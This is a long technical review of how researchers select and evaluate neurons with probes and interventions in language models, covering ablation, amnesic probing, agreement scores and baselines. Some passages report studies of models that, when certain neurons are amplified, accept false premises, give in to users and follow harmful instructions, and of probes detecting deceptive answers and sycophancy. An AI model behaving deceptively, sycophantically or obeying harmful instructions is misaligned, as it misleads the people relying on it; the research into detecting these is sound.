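Some researchers choose neurons with one probe and evaluate them with another. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) used an L1-penalised probe to choose neurons that distinguish AI-generated from human text, and a separate L2-penalised probe to evaluate them. For each of six text generators, the L1 probe consistently chose between 45 and 62 of BERT's 9,216 neurons (768 in each of 12 layers). A probe on these neurons alone scored between 86.5% and 97.2%, compared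 with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216.

This is strong evidence that a few neurons are enough for good detection. But to separate the factors, the researcher needs a second probe and must also give it a second ranking. Blicharz and Grunwald make such a comparison in an appendix, between their L1 selection and a selection based on each neuron's own AUROC. Of the neurons chosen by either method, only 5% to 19% were chosen by both.

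They prefer the L1 selection, but their figures don't show that it is better. For four of the generators, the sets weren't comparable in size, with 58 to 74 neurons for L1 and 238 to 784 for AUROC. It is also unclear whether a small drop in accuracy counts for or against a selection. The appendix describes replacing all the neurons outside the selection with their averages, in which case a small drop would favour the selection. However, the drops it gives for L1, between 0.03 and 0.11 points, match those from an earlier experiment that replaced the selected neurons, where a small drop means that the probe could do without them.

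Even a fair comparison can fail to distinguish two rankings if the task is too easy. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) used two methods to rank neurons, here the individual dimensions of attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one model, both methods ranked the same neuron first, and a classifier using only that neuron had an AUROC of 1.000. In three other models, single-neuron classifiers scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.969, but the two methods disagreed on the top neuron. The paper suggests that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. If more than one of them gives a nearly perfect score, accuracy can't determine their order.

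## How can a neuron ranking be judged without a probe?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking, so some researchers judge rankings without one. Antverg and Belinkov change the top-ranked neurons and check how the model's output changes. Fan and colleagues favour the rankings that agree most with the others.

Changing the neurons' values also addresses what Antverg and Belinkov call the second pitfall of neuron analysis, treating encoded information as if the model used it. A representation encodes a property if a probe can predict the property from the activations, but the model uses that information only if altering it changes the output. Suppose a neuron's activation is high for past-tense verbs and low for present-tense ones, but it has a weight of zero in every later computation. A probe could read tense from this neuron, but changing its value would not change the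 model's output.

### Ablation and translation

Antverg and Belinkov ran these tests in English, Spanish and French, mainly on M-BERT. The model received sentences with no words hidden, so it would normally reproduce each word. They changed the top k neurons at layer 2, 7 or 12 for every word that had the property, then let the remaining layers run.

They tried two kinds of change. Ablation sets the chosen neurons to zero. Translation moves them towards a different value of the property, for example from masculine to feminine:

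h′ = h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z) is the average vector for words with the current value and q(z′) is the average for the new value, as in Probeless. The formula applies only to the top k neurons. The coefficient α equals β for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero for the last neuron in the ranking. The experiments use β = 8, chosen after trials of values from 1 to 12. If the top neuron averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones, translating a masculine word to feminine raises that neuron by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

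The error rate is the share of words the model no longer reproduces correctly. A high error rate shows that the model uses the neurons, but not that it uses them for the property. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also measure "correct lemma, wrong value", the share of predictions that keep the word's dictionary form (its lemma) and change only the property. If the property is tense, "makes" becoming "made" counts. "Make" doesn't count because it is still present tense, and "prepared" doesn't because it is a different verb.

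For Spanish gender at layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons gave an error rate of 49%, and 37% of all predictions had the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Ablating the same 50 neurons gave 1% and 0% on the same two measures.

In most configurations, Antverg and Belinkov could ablate (set to zero) about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, and 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When they ablated 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but mostly by predicting meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, ablating the supposedly least important neurons worked better than ablating the most important ones.

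Ablating a neuron may have little effect because another neuron carries the same signal, which the model can still use. The neuron's usual value may also be close to zero, in which case setting it to zero changes very little. So a weak effect from ablation is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a neuron.

### Which ranking finds neurons that the model uses?

As Antverg and Belinkov translated more neurons, the share of predictions with the correct lemma and wrong value rose and then levelled off. They compared the rankings at that point. A better ranking should reach a higher share with fewer neurons. The number of neurons is in brackets:

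| Property | Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
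| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

In these nine rows, Probeless never needed more neurons than the linear or Gaussian ranking, although the linear ranking reached a higher share in four. Across all 24 combinations of language, property and layer in M-BERT, Probeless had the highest share in 19 and the linear ranking in five. The linear ranking beat the Gaussian ranking in 20 and tied with it in two.

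The order is quite different from the one that probes gave, where Probeless usually came last and the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but aren't the same. Probeless's lead is less clear in XLM-R, where it beat the linear ranking in 11 combinations, lost in eight and tied in five.

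Probeless also caused the most errors overall. In the Spanish gender example, 12 of the 49 points were other kinds of errors, so some of the top neurons in its ranking must also matter for things other than gender.

However, translation isn't a neutral test of these rankings, because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. For a property with two values, no other ranking could move the representation further with the same number of neurons. Probeless's high scores and high error rates may therefore both come partly from making a larger change. The linear ranking may benefit too, because in most configurations its top neurons overlapped more with Probeless's than the Gaussian ranking's did. A fairer comparison would adjust α so that every ranking moved the representation by the same distance.

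### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing, which Kumar and colleagues criticised, asks whether a model uses a property at all, without choosing individual neurons. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
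2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is h − (w · h)w.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

A property with many labels loses many directions in each round. Removing any directions can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones for comparison. Before any removal, BERT reproduced about 94% of words correctly:

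| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
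| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of encoded information that the model doesn't use. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information made word prediction very slightly better. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from the model and removed the information at individual layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

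Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy was unrelated to its importance for word prediction, with a rank correlation close to zero. But they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish this, and the number of directions removed varied greatly between properties. For dependencies, INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random also destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words. They accept that their results can't show which property matters more.

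The errors are more informative. In the version with hidden words, removing coarse parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also replaced function words with content words; for example, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such mistakes from a model that has lost part-of-speech information.

### What interventions can get wrong

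An intervention may remove more than the researcher intended, because other properties correlate with the target, as Kumar and colleagues showed, or because the method removes many directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the amnesic experiment with two more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average of all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and it is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

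Each cell gives the percentage of words correct after removing the property, followed by the percentage after removing as many random directions:

| Method | Type of dependency | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

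With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those cases give no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the other methods, removing the property always did more damage. Those results support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Removing dependencies caused a drop of 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

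An intervention can also change too little. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys", followed by a missing verb. The verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They measured two things:

- completeness (C), which is how fully an intervention changes the number of "boy" in the representation
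- selectivity (S), which here means how well it preserves the number of "keys", and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure

They combined the two into a reliability score:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

At the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector towards the opposite value instead of removing the information. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83.

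Canby and colleagues suggest that replacing a value works better than removing it because the result corresponds to a possible sentence. For example, "boy" can become "boys", but an English noun always has number. This may also help explain why translation worked better than ablation for Antverg and Belinkov. But Canby and colleagues measure completeness and selectivity with separately trained probes, so their test still depends on probes. Those probes weren't trained on vectors with number removed, which may have lowered the score of INLP, a removal method.

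Replacing a value can still produce unrealistic activations if the change is too large. With β = 8, translation moves the top neuron by eight times the usual difference between two values. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. But in some models the effect rose and fell, and the researchers suggest that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range. An extreme change shows that the neurons can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary use.

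The direction of an effect matters as well as its size. In the replication by Cavus and colleagues, setting MedGemma's selected neurons to zero lowered its accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, and doubling them lowered it to 46.7%. If these neurons simply caused hallucinations, setting them to zero should have raised accuracy. But the differences are small, and the selection could include neurons whose activity predicted correct answers.

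### Probes and interventions in large language models

Activation patching avoids unrealistic activations by copying real ones from another run of the model. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses it to study how models complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends with "fright", the second might end with "night". In the largest models tested from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This looks like evidence that the models plan the rhyme there.

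To test whether models use information at the line break to choose a rhyme, Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines then ended with the other rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, whichever layer they patched. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when they need it. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts per model, but the contrast is large. Qwen and Llama may still sometimes use the information at the line break, because the original rhyme was still available from the last word of the first line during the test.

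*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could tell whether a step in an addition problem had a digit carried over from the previous one, but that pushing the activations along the probe's direction wasn't enough to control the model's answer. The paper compared the effect with that of pushing them equally far in three random directions at right angles to the probe's. It gives a similar warning about this negative result, noting that the intervention changed only one token at one layer, so the model might still use carry information in some other form.

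A probe can also assign large weights to parts of a representation that have little effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each representation into a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One ranking was based on how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and the other on how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

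They then ablated three sets of features of equal size and counted how many answers flipped. In a test on statements that they hadn't used for the rankings, the results were:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.2 |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 8.5 |
| Random | 1.0 |

The first two rows differ partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the first set of features for its influence on the same output. The features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking still flipped far more answers than random ones, so the probe's weights contained some information about what the model uses. In the main experiment, however, ablating these features shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as ablating the first set, but flipped fewer answers.

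The probe's ranking also did not account for how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues included activity, the share of flipped answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%. Ranking neurons by weight has a similar problem with scale, since a large weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect.

### Agreement between methods

Fan and colleagues avoid both probes and interventions when they evaluate a ranking. Their hypothesis is that neurons which several methods select are more informative than the rest. They begin by showing how little probe accuracy separates the methods. For each part of speech, they trained a linear probe without penalties to tell words with that tag from an equal number of other words, using neurons from BERT. The average accuracies were:

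| Ranking | Top 30 neurons | Top 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, L2 (ridge) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, L1 (lasso) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 |

IoU ranks neurons by how often high activation coincides with the property. With 100 neurons, the best ranking beats a random choice by only 0.06. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe memorises the task, though a random set this large may contain plenty of information about parts of speech.

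They propose two scores instead, both based on the overlap between sets of top neurons. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. AvgOverlap is a method's average overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote also accounts for the order of the neurons. Each method gives s points to the first of its s top neurons, s − 1 to the second, and so on. The s neurons with the most points form a consensus set, and a method's NeuronVote is its overlap with that set.

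Suppose a researcher wants to score method C, using three neurons per method:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | neuron 9 | neuron 5 | neuron 2 |
| B | neuron 5 | neuron 2 | neuron 7 |
| C | neuron 5 | neuron 9 | neuron 4 |

Neuron 5 gets five points from A and B, neurons 9 and 2 get three each, and neuron 7 gets one. The consensus set is therefore 5, 9 and 2. C contains two of these, and the two sets contain four different neurons between them, so C's NeuronVote is 2/4 = 0.5. C's AvgOverlap is lower, at 0.35, which is the average of its overlaps with A (0.5) and B (0.2).

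For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, the NeuronVote scores were:

| Method | NeuronVote |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.532 |
| Linear, elastic net | 0.514 |
| Linear, L1 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.365 |
| Linear, L2 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 |

AvgOverlap gives the same order, except that L2 and IoU swap places. The highest AvgOverlap was only 0.269. Fan and colleagues write that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but that figure is for particular pairs of methods, such as Probeless and elastic net at one layer.

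Agreement also varied by layer. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, elastic net's NeuronVote fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layers are more strongly correlated, which makes L1-based methods less likely to select the same neurons as other methods. They call Probeless the most reliable method partly because its scores were steadier.

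### Does agreement show that a ranking is right?

Methods can agree because they share a bias. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. If a linear probe gives weight to the wrong neurons because of a spurious correlation in the data, all three may select those neurons and raise each other's scores.

The scores also depend on which methods are compared. If an exact copy of elastic net were added to the comparison, elastic net's AvgOverlap would rise from 0.258 to about 0.38, because it would overlap perfectly with the copy. It would then overtake Probeless, even though the copy would add no new information about the neurons.

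Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the results, and their own case study is nearly an example. Their new method, MeanSelect, takes the same difference between averages as Probeless and divides it by the range of the neuron's activations. MeanSelect had a NeuronVote between 0.40 and 0.48 in BERT, which they treat as a measure of confidence in the method. But MeanSelect overlapped most with Probeless, as they expected, since both methods are based on the same idea.

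A method that finds good neurons the others miss will get a low agreement score. Fan and colleagues consider this possibility "more theoretical than practical", as long as the comparison includes enough different methods. But the Gaussian method may be a real case. It had the lowest agreement score, yet Antverg and Belinkov found that even a linear probe was more accurate with a small set of the Gaussian method's top-ranked neurons than with the probe's own top-ranked neurons.

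Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose neurons A and B are identical and C carries separate information. One method might choose A and C while another chooses B and C. Both pairs contain the same information, but their overlap is only 1/3. The Gaussian method tends to avoid duplicates, so it is especially likely to get a low overlap score for this reason. Probeless doesn't avoid them, so it will share a neuron with almost any method that selects from the same group.

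Probeless also did best when Antverg and Belinkov translated neurons, but this supports the agreement scores less than it seems to. Translation shifts each neuron by the difference between its averages for two values of a property, so it favours neurons whose averages differ, and most of the methods compared look for much the same thing. Only the Gaussian method can also credit a neuron that varies more for one value than for another, and translation would hardly move such a neuron if its averages were similar.

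Agreement between rankings may be more useful for choosing which neurons to test than for deciding which ranking is correct. Cavus and colleagues found one neuron, at layer 16, that their probe selected for both general and biomedical questions in Gemma, and again for biomedical questions in MedGemma. They suggest intervening on that neuron alone, but haven't yet done so.

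## How should a probe be designed and reported in light of these criticisms?

Barez and colleagues end their review of probing with six standards. Researchers should:

- report control tasks
- use the simplest adequate probe
- test causal relevance
- show results for every layer, not just the best one
- distinguish encoded from used information
- check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits

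These standards cover memorisation and causal use, but they leave out the comparison of neuron rankings. They also rely on control tasks to rule out spurious correlations, which control tasks can't do because their labels are random. A hypothetical study can show how to add the missing tests.

### From claim to report

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 8 of a language model to predict whether a noun is singular or plural. The data are newspaper sentences with equal numbers of both, and the probe scores 95% on held-out sentences. She could be making any of three claims:

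- Number is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations.
- Number is localised, meaning that a few neurons carry most of the information.
- The model uses number, for example to choose between "is" and "are".

The 95% is evidence only for the first claim. Before running more tests, she should decide which claim she is making. If she tried several layers, she should also use separate validation data to choose one, because the highest of twelve test scores is partly due to luck.

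She first tests whether the probe has memorised individual nouns. She randomly holds out half of the nouns, keeping forms of the same noun, such as "dog" and "dogs", on the same side of the split, and trains on as many examples as before. Accuracy on the held-out nouns falls to 91%, so she can keep her claim and report both accuracies. If it had fallen to 50%, she would have had to limit the claim to nouns in the training data.

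Testing on new nouns doesn't rule out that the probe detects a correlated property, such as ending in "s". Suppose the final letter gives the right answer for 95% of the test nouns. A probe that detected only this letter would also score 95%, but it would get all the others wrong, including "children" and "bus". Her probe scores 70% on these exceptions and 96.3% on the other nouns, so it must detect more than the final letter. The gap suggests that it may still rely partly on that letter. She should report the 70% score and retrain the probe on data where the final letter doesn't predict number.

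She also tests the probe on interview transcripts, where it scores only 80%. The probe may have learned something specific to newspapers, or its threshold may just be wrong for the new data, and accuracy alone can't show which.

To choose the probe's capacity, she compares the linear probe with an MLP on the real task and on a control task that gives each noun form a random label. She runs the control task on the original split, because memorised labels can't help on new nouns. The linear probe scores 95% on the real labels and 68% on the random ones, while the MLP scores 96% and 90%. On held-out nouns, both score 91% on the real task, so the MLP's one-point lead on the original split probably comes from memorisation, and she keeps the linear probe. If only the MLP had succeeded on new nouns, she would have needed to report that grammatical number is present but not linearly accessible.

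Next come the baselines. The researcher adds a second test set of nouns such as "sheep" and "aircraft", which look the same in the singular and plural. Each occurs equally often as both, so the noun alone is no help:

| Input to the classifier | All nouns (%) | Nouns like "sheep" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final letter | 95 | 50 |
| Input embedding (layer 0) | 94 | 50 |
| Layer 8 of a random encoder | 90 | 60 |
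| The noun and the words on either side | 95 | 75 |
| Layer 8 of the trained model | 95 | 86 |

On all nouns, the layer 8 probe does no better than a classifier that sees only the final letter. The evidence that the model determines number from context is in the last column, where the probe scores 86% and a classifier that sees the neighbouring words scores 75%. These two figures belong in the abstract more than the 95% does. If the probe had also scored 75%, the researcher could still say that number is decodable from layer 8, but not that the model had done more than pass on the neighbouring words.

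### The same study's neurons

To test whether number is localised, she ranks the neurons in two ways, by probe weight and by Probeless, which compares average activations. She then gives the top ten from each ranking to two kinds of probe:

| | Top ten by weight | Top ten by Probeless | Ten random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88% | 85% | 71% |
| Gaussian probe | 90% | 91% | 76% |

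Both rankings beat random neurons with both probes, so ten well-chosen neurons carry much of the information. But which ranking is better depends on the probe, so she shouldn't call either set "the number neurons". If random neurons had scored 88%, she should have concluded that information about number is spread across the layer. She should also repeat the ranking on several samples of the data and report how many neurons recur.

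Showing that the model uses grammatical number requires an intervention. In sentences like "The sheep near the gate ___ hungry", the researcher moves the top ten neurons from their average activations for singular subjects to their averages for plural ones. The model switches from "is" to "are" in 40% of the sentences. Moving ten random neurons the same distance changes the verb in 4%. If the two figures had been equal, she would have had no evidence that the top ten neurons in particular matter. If neither change had had any effect, the model might still have been using a copy of the information elsewhere, so she would have needed to report the test as inconclusive.

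### Control tasks for whole texts

Many recent probes classify whole texts, for example as harmful or harmless. Researchers often adapt the control task by giving each text a random label. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a probe can use memorised labels in the test because the same words occur again. If each text occurs only once, even a probe that memorises every training text will score at chance in the test, so the control can't detect memorisation.

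*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort questions into three classes by the state of the available evidence. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels, and between 32.6% and 34.1%, which is chance, with shuffled labels. The paper takes this difference as a sign that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But shuffled labels would give chance accuracy on new examples whether the probes trained on real labels had detected the state of the evidence or a surface feature that correlated with it.

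*Cosine Misleads* has the same weakness. It gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, then calculates selectivity by subtracting the probe's accuracy on these random answers from its accuracy on the real task. If each question is in only one of the five folds, any probe's expected accuracy on the random answers is 25%, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

Shuffling labels is still a useful check for mistakes. *Excess Separability* points out that if a probe does well on random labels, information has probably leaked between the training and test data, usually because of how researchers built the folds or rescaled the activations.

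To measure memorisation, a control task has to assign its random labels to something that recurs in the data. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 requests written from 40 templates, and a probe predicts with 94% accuracy whether a request is polite. For the control task, the researcher randomly labels 20 templates "polite" and 20 "impolite", and gives every request its template's label. If the probe scores 92% on this task, it can recognise the templates and memorise a label for nearly all of them.

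Memorising templates can't help the probe predict the real labels if every template has equally many polite and impolite requests, but it could explain most of the 94% if most templates are nearly always polite or nearly always impolite. In that case, the researcher should hold out whole templates and report the accuracy on those, say 81%, instead. The same method works for topics, authors, or people and places that the texts mention, although each needs its own control.

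Positions in a sequence also recur. *Refit the Probe* studied models that track a changing state through a sequence, and its control swaps the complete series of labels between sequences. The label at the tenth position then comes from a different sequence but is still typical of tenth positions, so a control probe can learn whatever can be predicted from position alone. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, as expected from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%. This control is more informative than shuffling every label separately, because that would also have destroyed the link with position.

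When no suitable unit recurs in the data, researchers can change the representation instead of the labels. For news topics, Aduah and Meyer averaged the outputs of an untrained recurrent network over each article and trained a probe on the result. In Luganda, some layers of the trained models did worse than this baseline. A control with shuffled topics would not have revealed this, because even the weaker layers could have scored far above chance.

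### What can a classifier do with the text alone?

A surface baseline trains a classifier on the text, without the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple recipe for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It tests four kinds of input:

- single words
- single words and pairs of neighbouring words
- sequences of three to five characters within words
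- the number of characters in the prompt

For the first three, it trains logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which are higher for items that occur often in a prompt and lower for items found in most prompts. The number of characters is used directly as a score, without training. The text classifiers use the same eight folds as the probe, and the best of them becomes the baseline. Since a text classifier doesn't depend on the language model, its score can be the baseline for every model tested on the same data, as in *Structured but Silent*.

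The choice of baseline can greatly change how large a probe's advantage appears. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 recognised which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy. A control with shuffled labels scored 10.6%, TF-IDF scored 54.6%, and a probe on the input embeddings scored 54.5%. The layer 11 probe therefore led the shuffled control by 53 points and the two text baselines by 9, and only the 9-point gap is evidence of what the model's layers added.

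*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found an even smaller gap for probes that detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On Gemma 3 12B, a TF-IDF classifier, which is based on word counts, had AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. This gap shows only that the probe extracted something the TF-IDF classifier missed. The paper concludes that Llama's activations contain some information that isn't in the text, which can't be right if the model computed the activations from the text.

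Researchers should test surface classifiers under the same changes in data as the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several text classifiers, trained the best one on the paper's synthetic data and tested it on other datasets, where it did significantly worse than the activation probe. This is better evidence for the probe than a higher score on the synthetic data would have been, because word counts often reflect how a particular dataset was written.

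### Excess Separability and the trouble with baselines

*Excess Separability* looks for benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions were in a model's training data. Its probes try to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it hasn't. The two sets can also differ in topic or style, so the paper builds its surface classifier from four sources:

- the average of the input embeddings
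- sequences of three to five characters
- text statistics such as length, punctuation and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to a separate language model that has not trained on it

The excess is the probe's accuracy minus that of the surface classifier. On WikiMIA, a dataset that compares older Wikipedia text with text written after the models' training, the surface classifier scored about 85.5% without using the model under test. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about contamination from WikiMIA. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus with a random held-out portion, the surface classifier scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, so those sets were suitable for the test.

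A positive excess can still be misleading. In the paper's simulations with no contamination, the test should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time with 96 surface features, but 98.8% of the time with 1,200. The extra features lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to learn from the same examples, and the probe then beat it easily. Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the probe, since a larger baseline isn't necessarily stronger.

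The paper's solution is to compare layers with each other. In a simplified version with three layers, suppose the probe scores 60%, 63% and 66%. Weights of −1, 0 and 1 give a contrast of 66 − 60 = 6 points. Subtracting the same surface score from every layer leaves this unchanged, because the weights add up to zero:

Σ w(probe accuracy − surface accuracy) = Σ w(probe accuracy)

This removes the error in the surface score, but the contrast now measures whether the sets become easier to separate in later layers. It would therefore miss a difference that is equally easy to detect in every layer.

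It also wrongly assumes that surface differences are equally readable at every layer. In the paper, text that the models hadn't seen was split into two groups with different surface features, and probe accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, peaking in the middle. A middle layer can therefore beat the input embeddings just because it makes a surface difference easier to read. This weakens the common argument that a lead over layer 0 must reflect the property of interest. The paper's final method subtracts the layer profile of such a split from the probe's own.

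That correction was unreliable on real contaminated models. The paper tested a model whose developers had put a random subset of a benchmark's questions into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests detected contamination (p = 0.0075), but for the questions repeated 7 times rather than those repeated 50 times. Across eight random seeds, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution used to calculate the p-value. Allowing for this variation raised p to 0.0745, and the paper reports no detection. Anyone who subtracts a baseline from a probe's score should include the baseline's uncertainty in the error bars.

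### Holding out a whole type of error

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps for their test sets, then made versions with a wrong answer at one of the earlier steps. The errors were of five types, including adding one to the right answer, using the wrong unit and multiplying by ten. They tested whether linear probes could detect from the activations that the earlier work contained an error.

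The best probes had AUROCs above 0.98 in all five setups, four standard models and one of these models in a "thinking" mode. Two controls tested whether the probes had learned something narrower:

- Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probes hadn't memorised particular problems.
- Training on four types of error and testing on the fifth gave AUROCs of at least 0.916. Adding one was usually the hardest type, and wrong units scored 1.00 in every setup.

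The second control is stronger, because a probe that had learned five separate signs of error would fail on a sixth. But different error types could share a surface feature, such as unusual numbers. According to the paper, the error-free examples were also pooled across the splits, so the probes may have trained on some of the examples used to test them.

The input embeddings give a better idea of how much the surface features of the text matter. When the probe used only the last token, its AUROC at layer 0 was 0.500. It could hardly have scored higher, because the correct and incorrect versions share the prompt for the next step and so should end in the same token. The score therefore gives little support to Goel and colleagues' conclusion that the signal comes from the model's computation rather than the tokens. When they averaged over all tokens in Qwen2.5 3B, layer 0 already reached about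 0.91. No processing has happened at layer 0, so the average embedding of the words and digits must be enough to detect many errors. Their explanation, that later tokens have processed the error, cannot account for this score.

The deeper layers still did better, at up to 0.986 with averaging. A good next test would be to hold out error types for the layer 0 probe too. If that probe also scored above 0.9 on new types, the second control would provide little evidence about whether the model recognises errors.

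Goel and colleagues claim only "decodability, not causation". Their probe's score didn't predict whether the model would carry the error into its final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The activations may still contain this information, because the probe had learned to detect errors, not their consequences. A probe trained on the final outcome would test this directly.

### Ordering examples and classifying them

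AUROC measures how well a probe's scores rank positive examples above negative ones, while accuracy also depends on the threshold used to classify them. This ranking is of examples, not neurons. Suppose a probe gives two negative examples scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and two positive ones 0.8 and 0.9. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every positive example scores higher than every negative one. With a threshold of 0.5, however, it classifies all four as positive and is only 50% accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes it 100% accurate.

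New data can easily make a probe's threshold unreliable. A linear probe gives a representation h the score w · h + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. If text from a new source shifts every representation by the same vector d, every score changes by w · d. The order stays the same, but many examples may end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard formula for AUROC when the scores in each class follow a normal distribution:

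AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

Here s is the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s = 2, the AUROC is 0.921. With balanced classes and equal spread, the best threshold gives 84.1% accuracy. If all scores rise by two standard deviations and the threshold stays fixed, accuracy falls to 57.9% but the AUROC remains 0.921.

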